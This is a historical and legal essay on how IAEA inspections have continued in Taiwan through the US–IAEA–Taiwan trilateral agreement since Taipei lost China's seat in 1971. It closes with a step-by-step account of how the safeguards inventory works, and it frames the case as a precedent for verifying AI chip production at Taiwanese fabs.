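# Nuclear Inspections in Taiwan Through the US–IAEA–Taiwan Agreement, and Their Lessons for Verifying Chip Production

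## Taiwan, the IAEA and the things inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a Vienna-based organisation of states that inspects nuclear sites to check that the material there does not go into weapons. Taiwan has been outside it since December 1971, when the government in Taipei lost China's seat. The agency does not count the island as a state, but its inspectors still go there. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Safeguards are the agency's system of declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections. A footnote to that figure reads "And Taiwan, China." In the next footnote, the agency disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any territory.

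The inspections rest on agreements that Taipei made before it lost its seat at the IAEA. The main one is the trilateral agreement, which the IAEA, the United States and the Republic of China (the official name of the state on Taiwan) signed on 6 December 1971. The United States has acted as guarantor ever since. Taiwan twice took up covert weapons work despite the inspections, and American pressure stopped it both times, in 1976–1978 and in 1988.

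A similar problem could arise over computer chips. AI chips are processors built for training or running large AI models. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced ones, largely at fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) in Taiwan, for firms such as Nvidia that design chips but do not manufacture them. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would limit the computing power used to train a model or require owners to register their chips. Whoever checks such a rule needs to know how many chips exist. It is easiest to start counting at the fabs, because they are few and very large, whereas finished chips are small and spread across the world. Inspectors would then have to work in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and which probably could not sign the agreement in its own name.

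### Two governments of China

The Republic of China governed the mainland until 1949, when it lost a civil war to the Communists, who formed the government of the People's Republic of China in Beijing on 1 October. Chiang Kai-shek's government moved to Taiwan, where it still claimed to be the government of all China and kept China's seat at the United Nations. According to the United Nations, no proposal to change who held the seat passed until 1971.

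On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly (1971) recognised the representatives of the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representatives. It decided to expel "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the United Nations and "all the organizations related to it". The resolution does not use the word Taiwan. *The inevitable vote*, in the newsletter chinabooksreview, describes the vote as the only one by which the United Nations has in effect expelled a member. Formally, though, the Assembly decided who represented China, which remained a member throughout, so Taipei had no separate seat to keep.

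Beijing holds that Taiwan is a Chinese province and so has no right to take part in an organisation of sovereign states. The Diplomat (2021) points out that UN bodies do not always require statehood, since Palestine has permanent observer status, but Taiwan's attempts to gain lesser representation have mostly failed too.

The IAEA has its own members and governing bodies, so it had to decide separately who would hold China's seat. It usually followed the UN General Assembly. In 1970 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, declined to act on any proposal to change China's representation and accepted the credentials of the delegate from Taipei. It cited the Assembly's position at the time and a 1950 recommendation that other UN organs take that position into account. As late as 27 September 1971, the conference elected "China", which then still meant Taipei, to the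 Board of Governors, the smaller body that makes most of the agency's decisions (IAEA, *Election of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1971).

About ten weeks later, the same reasoning worked against Taipei. In December 1971 the Board seated Beijing and excluded Chiang's representatives on Romania's initiative, according to the Romanian deputy foreign minister's *Proposal from Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu to Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ecobescu, 1972). The safeguards agreements stayed in force because the agency can also make them with non-members. Inspectors were back on the island by October 1972, when they looked over an unfinished reactor, according to the *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1972).

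### Plutonium and reprocessing

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent of a lighter form, uranium-235. In a reactor, uranium-235 atoms split and give off heat and neutrons. Some neutrons split more atoms and keep the reaction going. Others are absorbed by uranium-238, which turns into plutonium over the following days. Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some plutonium, whatever its owner built it for. States have made nuclear weapons from two materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which has a far larger share of uranium-235 than natural uranium.

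The new plutonium is inside the used fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and with waste so radioactive that people need heavy shielding to approach it. Nobody can make a weapon from the plutonium until it has been chemically separated from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. Reprocessing small amounts requires only a hot cell, a shielded room where operators handle radioactive material by remote control, but larger amounts require a whole plant.

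Reprocessing also makes nuclear material harder to account for and easier to steal. Used fuel comes in rods, which inspectors can count, and anyone stealing one would have to move a heavy, dangerously radioactive object. Separated plutonium is a bulk material, so inspectors have to weigh and sample it, and every measurement has a margin of error. A small container of it is also much easier to carry off than a rod.

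American officials applied this reasoning to Taiwan in 1973. According to declassified records collected in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999), State Department scientists estimated that Taiwan's research reactor, at full capacity, could produce enough plutonium in one year for a test weapon. Taiwan would have had to reprocess the fuel to extract that plutonium, so Washington focused on reprocessing over the next fifteen years and tolerated the reactor for most of that time.

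### What safeguards cover

Much safeguards work is bookkeeping. A site's operator declares what it holds and reports what comes in and goes out. Inspectors check these records by counting items, measuring radiation and taking samples. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

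How much of a country comes under this system depends on the type of agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA defines these as covering all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. The older item-specific safeguards cover only the material, equipment and facilities that the agreement specifies, under rules that the agency published as INFCIRC/66 (short for "information circular", the label on the agency's published agreements). In 2024 the IAEA applied item-specific safeguards in three states, India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the treaty.

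Taiwan fits neither group well. Its government ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but its agreements with the IAEA are item-specific. In the trilateral agreement, published as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972), the Republic of China promised not to put any item to military use "while it is listed in the Inventory". The list can grow, because plutonium from a listed reactor comes under safeguards as soon as it forms, and a building does for as long as it holds listed material. But the promise does not cover a laboratory that Taiwan equips from other sources and keeps apart from everything on the list.

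Comprehensive agreements also had a gap, because inspectors worked mainly from what states declared. In the early 1990s, undeclared material and activities were discovered in two states with such agreements. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with a model for the Additional Protocol, which supplements a safeguards agreement by giving the agency broader information and broader access to locations (IAEA, 2021). Both rounds of covert work in Taiwan came before the protocol, so inspectors there had only the narrower type of agreement.

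### Why Taiwan wanted a reactor

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Chiang's government doubted that American nuclear forces would deter a move from the mainland, so it decided to seek its own weapon. Burr takes this explanation from the researchers David Albright and Corey Gay, who interviewed people familiar with the programme. Hsu Cho-yun, a Taiwanese historian with contacts in the security bureaucracy, told the American embassy in June 1966 that Chiang himself was the driving force. Hsu named a military research body, the Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology (CSIST), as the main organisation in the project.

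The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which would run the reactor, was next to CSIST. *Nuclear Weapons*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, dates INER to 1965 and places both institutes on the same site about 43 kilometres southwest of Taipei, inside a shared security perimeter. An outsider could not easily tell where civilian research ended and military research began.

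The IAEA came across the project almost by accident in April 1966, when one of its teams was in Taiwan to study sites for two civilian power reactors. An official of the state power company asked the team to look at a site for a third, a "pilot plant", but would give no details. Burr recounts that an American on the team realised the military was behind the request and took his concerns to the embassy.

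CSIST's plan was called the "Hsin Chu Program". The Defence Ministry proposed to buy a reactor, a heavy water plant and a plant to separate plutonium from the German company Siemens. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so the owner does not depend on another country for enriched fuel. The American embassy in Taipei wanted Washington to block the sale, but the State Department refused in March 1967. It replied that the United States could not in good faith object as long as the contract included IAEA safeguards, and that possible weapons research was irrelevant. The department was relying heavily on inspections that nobody had yet tested on an unwilling host.

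Opposition inside Taiwan had more effect. Chiang's government asked the physicist Wu Ta-you, who had just arrived from the United States to head a science advisory committee, to review the plan. *A Footnote to the History of Our Country’s “Nuclear Energy” Policies* (Wu, 1988) contains the report he wrote that July and his memories of the affair. Siemens had estimated the cost at 120 million US dollars, when the country's foreign-exchange reserves, as Wu recalled, were a few tens of millions. Wu expected the cost to exceed 140 or 150 million. He also doubted that Taiwan could train the thousands of scientists and engineers the plan required, and he warned that a separation plant would make other countries suspect a weapons programme, especially because CSIST also wanted to build rockets.

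Wu advised the government to build only the reactor and to accept the IAEA's terms, so that the United States might sell it heavy water. He also recommended that a civilian committee run the programme instead of the Defence Ministry. His better-known strategic argument comes from a note he added in 1988. In it, he argued that a small island could not survive a nuclear strike and retaliate, and that owning nuclear weapons would invite an attack. The note is weak evidence of what he told Chiang in 1967.

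By Wu's account, a senior official told him on 12 August 1967 that Chiang had accepted all of Wu's suggestions. The Siemens deal fell through, and Burr also gives Wu's advice as the apparent reason. The military remained interested after the plan was dropped. In 1969 Taiwan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from the United States, which refused. That year Taiwan also ordered the Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR), a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor, from Canada for INER. India used a reactor of the same model to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

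On paper, this was close to Wu's recommendation of a single reactor at a research institute under international inspection. According to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), the safeguards agreement for the TRR took effect on 13 October 1969. Construction had begun about a month earlier. Meanwhile, people at CSIST called Wu a traitor. Looking back in 1988, he regretted only that his words had not affected what happened afterward.

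### Main events

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 October 1949 | The Communists form the government of the People's Republic of China in Beijing |
| 18 July 1955 | The United States and the Republic of China sign an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation |
| 21 September 1964 | The two governments and the IAEA sign their first three-way safeguards agreement |
| October 1964 | China tests its first nuclear weapon |
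| July 1967 | Wu Ta-you objects to the Defence Ministry's nuclear plan |
| 13 October 1969 | The safeguards agreement for the TRR enters into force |
| 23 February 1971 | The IAEA's Board approves the request for a new three-way agreement |
| 25 October 1971 | The UN General Assembly gives China's seat to the People's Republic |
| 6 December 1971 | The IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States sign the trilateral agreement |
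| December 1971 | The IAEA's Board seats Beijing and excludes Taipei |
| April 1973 | The TRR begins operating |
| September 1976 | Taipei promises Washington that it will not develop nuclear weapons |
| 1977 | Under American pressure, Taiwan shuts the TRR for a time and dismantles its hot-cell laboratory |
| 1979 | The United States ends diplomatic relations with Taipei; the two sides now deal through nominally private offices |
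| 1987 | Taiwan begins work on another reprocessing facility |
| 1988 | Under American pressure, Taiwan dismantles the facility and closes the TRR for good |
| 1997 | The IAEA's Board approves the model for the Additional Protocol |
| 30 June 2025 | The IAEA counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, "And Taiwan, China" |

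## Finding a legal basis to inspect a non-member

American inspectors were the first to check nuclear material in Taiwan. They worked under the cooperation agreement of 18 July 1955, in which the United States supplied equipment and fuel for peaceful use and kept the right to verify that use. Both governments wanted the IAEA to take over as soon as practicable, and on 21 September 1964 they signed a three-way agreement with the agency to transfer the task. The IAEA published it as INFCIRC/72, *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement*, and the document's full title refers to Taiwan's government as "China".

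Agreements of this kind were routine. According to the IAEA's *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1972), more than twenty were in force by June 1972, each between the agency, the United States and a country that bought American nuclear goods, including Argentina and Venezuela. The agency calls them transfer agreements because they transfer the work of inspection from the supplier to the IAEA. Taiwan's agreement was one of these, and it was not written with a non-member in mind.

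### The agreements and the votes of 1971

The TRR came from Canada, so the arrangement for American supplies did not cover it. The agency and the Republic of China signed a separate agreement for it, INFCIRC/133 of October 1969. The agency classed the agreement as a "unilateral submission", meaning that a government had put its own site under safeguards. In 1972 the only other entry in that category was Mexico's. Neither Canada nor the United States was a party, so the agreement had no guarantor, even though it covered the reactor that most worried other governments.

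The 1964 agreement was also becoming outdated because it predated the INFCIRC/66 rules. On 23 February 1971 the IAEA's Board approved a request from Washington and Taipei for a new three-way agreement, but the parties did not sign it for another nine months. Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions (United Nations, 1971).

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, signed the trilateral agreement in Vienna on 6 December, six weeks after that vote, with Tsiang-chang Liu signing for the Republic of China and Dwight Porter for the United States. On 9 December the Board adopted Romania's resolution on the representation of China, which resembled the Assembly's. The timing looks deliberate, though the text of the agreement includes no reason for it.

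The agreement took effect on signature. If it had required ratification, the agency might have had to accept the ratification document from a government that its Board had just excluded. Without the new agreement, the 1964 agreement would have stayed in force and still given inspections a legal basis. But an agreement that the Director General signed after the UN vote was harder to dismiss as outdated.

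Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrongly states in *IAEA* (2025) that Taiwan signed INFCIRC/158, the 1971 trilateral agreement, in 1964. The IAEA text on the commission's own website lists the agreement of 21 September 1964 as a separate, earlier one. The mistake matters because it puts the signature seven years before the UN vote rather than six weeks after it.

After the Board's decision, the agency ended or began to phase out its technical cooperation and research support in Taiwan. Unlike inspection, technical aid was a benefit of membership. The agency continued safeguards, and its report for the year to June 1972 still listed both agreements as in force. The report also listed three reactors in Taiwan among the installations covered: the TRR, a small reactor at Hsinchu and a zero-power research reactor at Lungtan.

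### The dispute of 1972

It was still undecided whether inspectors could go to Taiwan. Telegrams from the Romanian embassy in Vienna describe the argument in unusual detail. But Romania had sponsored the December resolution and wanted to be useful to Beijing, and its diplomats often repeated what agency officials had told them, so the telegrams are better evidence of the positions people took than of their motives.

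The agency published the trilateral agreement on 8 March 1972, three months after the signing. According to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (1972), dated 15 March, the agency published it under American pressure and waited until after the Board's 29 February meeting so that the Board would not discuss inspections in Taiwan. The agency's Legal Department held that agreements signed before the December resolution remained valid unless the Board decided otherwise, and that the resolution did not rule out inspections. If no member objected to the published text, the Secretariat (the agency's permanent staff) would take that as acceptance.

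The opponents therefore had to win a vote to stop the inspections, which could go ahead as long as the supporters avoided a vote.

By April the Secretariat was planning a visit for May or June, linked to a Canadian delivery of nuclear material. *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (Aninoiu, 1972) reports the Secretariat's reasoning that the agency had a duty to apply safeguards and that nobody had relieved it of that duty. The Secretariat also reasoned that Taiwan had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that a ban on inspections would endanger security in the Far East.

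Aninoiu also listed the supporters, who included the United States, Canada, the American deputy director general John Hall, the Inspector General Rudolf Rometsch, and the Japanese head of the Legal Department. The Japanese official said openly that his government feared for Japan's security if the inspections stopped. So the legal opinion came from a department whose head had a national interest in the answer, although that does not make the opinion wrong.

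Eklund wanted to go to Beijing to discuss the inspections and China's participation in the agency. The Secretariat was prepared to carry out the inspection "in a tacit manner" while giving Beijing all the details. The visit did not take place that spring. In September, a safeguards department official told the Romanians that Eklund now intended to check the Canadian reactor. The Secretariat would feel obliged to do so unless the Board or the General Conference cancelled the agreements and forbade inspections that autumn (Popescu, 1972, *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu*). In March, the Romanians had described Eklund as generally willing to cut ties with Taipei's representatives, which makes it more likely that he acted from a sense of legal duty than from sympathy for Taipei.

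Neither body acted, and the Secretariat set the inspection for 23–25 October. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, it went ahead mainly at Canada's request. Lewis Solem, the American head of the agency's Far East inspections section, would check the reactor and equipment the United States had delivered earlier. Canada's deputy representative said his government would explain the visit to Beijing. He planned to argue that inspections protected the whole region, including China, and that a supplier shared responsibility for the peaceful use of what it sold.

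On this visit, Solem got a first look at the unfinished building and first met the people who would run it. The agency's operations director said afterwards that "nothing worrying" had come up, according to a telegram in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He was more concerned about the future, because within two or three years the reactor might make 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year. The telegram gives the reactor's power as 600 megawatts instead of 40, so its other figures may also be wrong. Rometsch and the lawyers wanted the inspections to continue, and the Secretariat expected a second one around mid-1973.

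Canada's approach to Beijing failed. A Chinese diplomat in Vienna told the Romanians that the Canadian embassy had contacted the Foreign Ministry in Beijing, hoping for its tacit approval. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Beijing replied that it accepted no future contact between the IAEA and Taiwan and rejected any further inspections there.

Beijing did little to enforce this position. China's ambassador in Vienna had earlier said that China would deal with the agency only if it ended all contact with Taipei. But by November, the Romanians had concluded from a Chinese speech at the United Nations that Beijing was content to stay out of the agency for a time anyway. Both the Secretariat and the Romanians believed that ending the inspections would not bring China in.

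Romania considered the October visit a clear violation of the December resolution, but the embassy advised against raising it at the Board's next meeting unless China requested it. It suggested warning Eklund privately instead. The inspections continued partly because China, their main opponent, had not taken up its place in Vienna, and Romania did not want to press China's case without being asked.

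### Whom the agreements bound

Beijing stated its general view of Taipei's treaties on 29 September 1972, less than four weeks before the inspection. In a message to the UN Secretary-General, reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977), the Chinese foreign minister wrote that his government would examine treaties made by Chinese governments before 1 October 1949 and decide which to recognise. He wrote that Chiang's side had no right to represent China after that date, and that any multilateral treaty it had since joined in China's name was "illegal and null and void". Beijing would study those later treaties only to decide whether to join them itself.

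Every safeguards agreement for Taiwan was made after 1949. If they were treaties of the Chinese state, and Beijing was its only government, Taipei had never had the authority to make them. In Beijing's view, the IAEA would then have been dealing with people who had no standing to admit its inspectors or promise them anything.

The Secretariat's lawyers read the December decision more narrowly. In their view, the Board had decided who represented China in the agency but had not cancelled any contract, although it could have. Continued inspection also rests on the assumption that the agreements bind the authorities who control the sites, whatever other states call them. The trilateral agreement fits this assumption fairly well, since it covers items "within the jurisdiction of the Government of the Republic of China". Beijing did not control the reactors and could not have given inspectors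 access to them.

The agency's position had a weakness. Taipei could keep its promise in practice, but it had made that promise as the government of China, under a name that the agency's own Board no longer accepted. Inspections also required working contact with Taipei's officials, which Romania believed the resolution had ended. The plan to inspect quietly and keep Beijing informed suggests that the Secretariat knew this was awkward.

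Beijing's statement also had a gap, because it mentioned only multilateral treaties. The TRR agreement was bilateral, and lawyers could argue over whether a three-party safeguards agreement was multilateral in the sense Beijing intended. Beijing's reply to Canada in November made its policy clear but did not settle the legal question. The trilateral agreement allows a party to take a dispute to arbitration, but Beijing was not a party and could hardly have claimed to be one without accepting that the agreement existed.

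The practical argument for continuing the agency's inspections was stronger than the legal one. Declaring the agreements void would have left Taiwan with the same reactors and fewer checks on their use. The TRR was covered by a two-party agreement, so no other state had agreed to take over inspections there. For American supplies, the United States would have regained its own right to inspect, so Beijing's position would have led to American inspectors replacing international ones.

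### Taiwan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Eklund's staff also relied on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Taiwan's standing under it is disputed. The Republic of China ratified the treaty in January 1970, while it still held China's seat. According to the assessment the White House sent to Congress in January 2014, Taiwan had not yet concluded the required comprehensive safeguards agreement when its status changed, and it could not conclude one afterwards.

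When Beijing later joined the treaty, it called Taipei's ratification "illegal". Taipei has said it will keep observing the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The American government considers Taipei bound by it, as President Obama told Congress in a message printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2014).

NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and other threats, says instead that Taiwan ceased to be a party to the treaty after losing its UN seat, but promised in the 1971 trilateral agreement to keep respecting the treaty's terms. However, the agreement never mentions the treaty, and in it Taipei promised only to keep listed items out of military use. Taipei's commitment to the treaty rests on its ratification and its own later statements.

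If Taiwan is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it owes the IAEA a comprehensive safeguards agreement that it has no means of concluding. If it is not a party, no treaty requires it to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. The White House assessment found "no apparent legal obligation" for Taiwan to accept such inspection, apart from Taipei's own view of its duties under the treaty. The United States therefore had to get the same coverage by other means.

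The trilateral agreement was about American exports, but a legal fiction extended it to Taiwan's whole nuclear programme. Other suppliers had a duty to require safeguards, but they had no agreement under which the IAEA could apply them in Taiwan, so they could not meet that duty if they traded with Taiwan directly. For certain supplies involving Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, the United States let suppliers treat their goods as American, which put the goods on the list of items under the trilateral agreement. Taipei in turn accepted that everything nuclear on the island counted as American, whatever its origin.

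### The break of 1979 and China's entry in 1984

On 1 January 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing and ended diplomatic relations with Taipei. It therefore no longer recognised the government whose conduct it guaranteed under the trilateral agreement.

Congress dealt with the problem in the Taiwan Relations Act of 10 April 1979 (reprinted in Dumbaugh, 1998, *Taiwan*). The act approved the continuation of every treaty and agreement in force between the two governments on 31 December 1978, until it was lawfully ended. That date was the last day of US recognition, so the act left no gap in the agreements' force during the first months of 1979. References to foreign countries or governments in American law were to include Taiwan.

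One clause barred American agencies from refusing or revoking a nuclear export licence for Taiwan on the ground that the United States had no diplomatic relations with it. This also protected the inspections, since the United States made its nuclear supplies conditional on them. A ban on exports would have removed much of Taipei's reason to cooperate.

The act also created a way for the two sides to deal with each other. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a non-profit corporation registered in the District of Columbia, would make, carry out and enforce agreements for the American government. Taiwan would set up a counterpart, now the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). Both are private in form, but government departments do their work. For nuclear matters, AIT's designated representatives include the departments of State, Energy and Defense, and TECRO's is Taiwan's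 nuclear regulator.

The American statute ensured only that the United States would continue to honour the trilateral agreement. It could not bind the IAEA or Beijing. The agreement survived internationally because no party used its right to leave on six months' notice and the IAEA kept sending inspectors.

The inspections in Taiwan continued after China joined the IAEA in 1984 and gained a voice inside the agency. This was the opposite of what Beijing had demanded from Canada in 1972. In practice, Beijing came to tolerate the agreements, which it could do without accepting that Taipei had ever had the right to sign them.

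The IAEA and Taiwan later worked together in ways that avoided the question. Since 1995 Taiwan's regulator has posted a nuclear expert to the island's unofficial office in Austria to work with the agency. Taiwan could not conclude an Additional Protocol of its own, so on 25 March 1998, fourteen years after Beijing joined the agency, the IAEA's head of safeguards wrote to the regulator's chairman and proposed applying the protocol's measures anyway. The chairman accepted by letter on 26 June, and the exchange of letters served in place of a treaty. According to the White House assessment, Taiwan's nuclear power programme was the first to which the IAEA applied the measures.

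### The 2014 agreement

The trilateral agreement has no fixed end date. It lasts as long as the 1955 cooperation agreement between the United States and the Republic of China, or "a new superseding agreement for cooperation". If the cooperation agreement lapsed without a successor, most of the trilateral agreement would lapse too, although inspections of plutonium already produced from listed items would continue.

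Washington and Taipei replaced the 1955 agreement on 4 April 1972, less than six months after the UN voted to seat Beijing and about five weeks after President Nixon's joint communiqué with Beijing in Shanghai. By 2013 the 1972 agreement was close to expiring, and the United States could no longer sign a new one with the Republic of China as a government. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) therefore signed its replacement in Washington on 20 December 2013. The new agreement entered into force on 22 June 2014, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S* (2025).

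In a short paragraph of the new agreement, AIT and TECRO agree to treat it as the "superseding agreement" that the 1971 text had allowed for. The IAEA did not sign the new agreement, and neither AIT nor TECRO is formally a government, so a sceptic could question whether they can extend a treaty in this way. The 1971 text does not specify who must make the superseding agreement, which weakens this objection, and the IAEA has accepted the result in practice.

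The new agreement requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in Taiwan and treats inspection under the trilateral agreement as fulfilling that requirement. The new agreement also put the old fiction in writing by treating all nuclear material and reactor equipment on the island, from the day it took effect, as if the United States had supplied it under the agreement. No more material or equipment may enter Taiwan, or be made there, without the written consent of both sides, so the United States can veto Taiwan's nuclear imports from any country.

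The terms on reprocessing and enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235) are stricter still. TECRO must ensure that nobody acting with the authorities' knowledge has a plant in Taiwan for enrichment, reprocessing, producing heavy water or making plutonium fuel. It must also prevent any other activity related to enrichment or reprocessing. The ban applies wherever the equipment comes from, so it covers the separately equipped laboratory that the item-specific agreement of 1971 could miss. Laboratories may examine used fuel or stabilise it for storage if both sides agree. The United States accepts no matching ban on its own territory.

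American negotiators have had trouble getting other countries to promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, a commitment known in the field as the "gold standard". A U.S. Senate committee that considered the Taiwan agreement together with others discussed whether Washington should demand this promise from every nuclear partner. Taiwan had no enrichment or reprocessing plants in 2014 and had not told the United States that it wanted to build any, so the promise required it to give up little at the time. Taiwan also depended on American cooperation for its nuclear fuel, which gave Washington unusually strong leverage.

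In return, the agreement gave Taipei advance American consent to ship used fuel to France for reprocessing, with 30 days' notice before each shipment. Storage pools at two of Taiwan's power plants were filling up, and the state power company had been considering reprocessing in France since at least 1998. Waste from reprocessing may return to Taiwan, but separated plutonium may return only with a further written agreement.

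If Taiwan breaks the agreement's main terms, ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, or sets off a nuclear explosive, the United States may stop cooperating and demand the return of what it supplied, along with any plutonium made from it. The United States must pay fair market value for what it takes back. The agreement also lets the United States carry out its own inspections if the IAEA cannot, an arrangement called fallback safeguards.

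The agreement has no end date, but either side may leave on one year's notice. Even then, its controls remain in effect as long as the items they cover are in Taiwan and usable. The trilateral agreement may therefore depend on an agreement that either office can cancel, but cancelling it would not free Taiwan to reprocess the fuel it already has.

### How the IAEA names Taiwan

The IAEA took a long time to settle on a name for Taiwan. Its 1972 report used "China, Republic of" in the tables of treaties and agreements, "China" in the list of reactors, and "Taiwan" in the paragraph on ending technical aid. It still used "China, Republic of" in its twenty-first annual report. In response, the UN Secretary-General circulated a note in October 1977 containing the text of the 1971 resolution and Beijing's statement that Taipei's treaties were void.

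The IAEA was much more careful in its report of August 2025, which counts 191 states and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. The agency thereby acknowledges that an agreement covers the island without counting Taiwan as a state. The name is closer to Beijing's position than the old one was, but the agency still disclaims any opinion on legal status. It printed nearly the same disclaimer in 1972, under the table that listed the Republic of China's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

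## Deciding what inspectors may see

IAEA inspectors in Taiwan work from a list that the trilateral agreement calls the Inventory. Most of the text the IAEA published is about reporting: who tells the agency about new material and equipment, how soon, and what happens when something moves or leaves the island.

### The promises and the list

Taiwan promised to keep listed items out of military use. This is stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans nuclear explosives but allows other military uses, such as submarine reactors. The United States made a matching promise about plutonium and enriched uranium it received from Taiwan, and agreed to let the IAEA inspect that material on American soil. Each government therefore has its own inventory, though Taiwan's matters far more.

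The agency agreed to apply safeguards to everything listed to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses it for military purposes. The United States suspended its own right to inspect items, but only while they remain on Taiwan's list. If an item comes off the list but stays in Taiwan, the United States regains its right to inspect it.

Taiwan's inventory has three categories.

| Category | What it contains | Example |
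| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Equipment, facilities and material from the United States; plutonium and other fissionable material made with them; any other nuclear material that an operator uses in them | An American reactor and all the fuel in it |
| II | Any facility while it holds equipment or material from Category I | A storage pool with American fuel in it |
| III | Nuclear material that belongs in Category I but that the agency has exempted, or for which it has suspended safeguards | A small quantity that the INFCIRC/66 rules exempt |

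When an operator loads uranium into an American-supplied reactor, the uranium goes on the list, no matter who sold it. The reactor itself stays on the list even when it is empty, whereas a reactor from another country comes off once all the listed fuel has been removed.

The first inventory listed what the agency was already inspecting under the 1964 agreement. The agency sends both governments a copy of the inventory every twelve months, and at other times if either government asks two weeks ahead. Washington can therefore compare the inventory with US export records.

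### A fuel delivery, step by step

Suppose an American company ships 20 tonnes of enriched uranium fuel to a power reactor in Taiwan, and that the reactor itself came from another country and is not yet on the list.

1. The fuel arrives. Washington and Taipei normally have two weeks to notify the agency jointly. They give the composition, form and quantity of the fuel, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the names of sender and recipient. For a large shipment they also owe the agency as much advance notice as possible.
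2. The agency has 30 days to reply. It either confirms that it has listed the fuel, as of the date of the reply, or tells both governments that it cannot apply safeguards to it. In that case it may add when, or on what conditions, it could.
3. Taipei notifies the agency that it wants to move the fuel into the reactor. The agency has never accepted this reactor for the list, so Taipei must wait for its acceptance before the move. The reactor then goes into Category II.
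4. The reactor runs and plutonium forms in the fuel. Taipei works out how much and includes the figure in its regular reports. The plutonium counts as listed from the moment it forms, even if the report reaches Vienna months later.
5. The operator moves the used fuel to a storage pool. If the pool is new to the agency, Taipei again has to wait for acceptance. The pool is then on the list for as long as the fuel is there.

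The fuel can go unlisted for up to 44 days after it arrives. During that time, Taiwan's promise to the IAEA does not cover it, but the United States still has the right to inspect it, because that right is suspended only for listed items.

The joint notice is the strongest part of the procedure, because Taiwan could hide a delivery only if the United States also left it out of the report. As a small concession, the governments may report shipments of up to one tonne of natural uranium and similar raw material at intervals of up to three months.

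After delivery, the agency depends on Taipei's reports, which no second government confirms. For plutonium, the agency can check the calculation itself. If the parties disagree about the amount, the agency's figure applies until they agree.

Such a disagreement could involve a lot of plutonium. Used fuel from a power reactor is roughly 1 per cent plutonium, so the 20 tonnes in the example would contain about 200 kilograms. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium the agency uses 8 kilograms, so a 4 per cent error in the calculation would equal one significant quantity. The error would matter most at a reprocessing plant, where inspectors would compare the calculated figure with the amount of plutonium that comes out.

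The agreement also controls how material leaves Taiwan. When fuel returns to the United States, it comes off Taiwan's list on arrival, and the plutonium in it goes onto the American list. Taipei may send listed items to a third country only if the agency has arranged to inspect them there or accepts other, similar safeguards. A shipment of used fuel to France under the 2014 agreement would have to meet this condition.

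### When the agency cannot do its job

Under Section 7 of the agreement, a reactor automatically comes off the list if the IAEA's Board finds that the agency cannot ensure the reactor is free of military use. This seems perverse at first, because Taipei's promise in the trilateral agreement covers only listed items and so lapses for the reactor under suspicion.

The delisting makes sense because the United States can then inspect the reactor again under its cooperation agreement with Taipei. The trilateral agreement leaves that agreement intact, so Taipei is still bound by its promise of peaceful use. If Washington asks, the agency may share what it knows about the reactor to help American inspectors, but it is not required to.

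The procedure for a violation is slower. The Board first calls on the government to correct the violation "forthwith" and makes whatever reports it thinks appropriate. If the government has not fully done so "within a reasonable time", which the agreement does not define, the Board can release the agency from its duty to inspect. It can also use the penalties in the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, which include stopping the agency's assistance, calling for the return of material and suspending a member's rights. The Board also reports violations to the UN Security Council.

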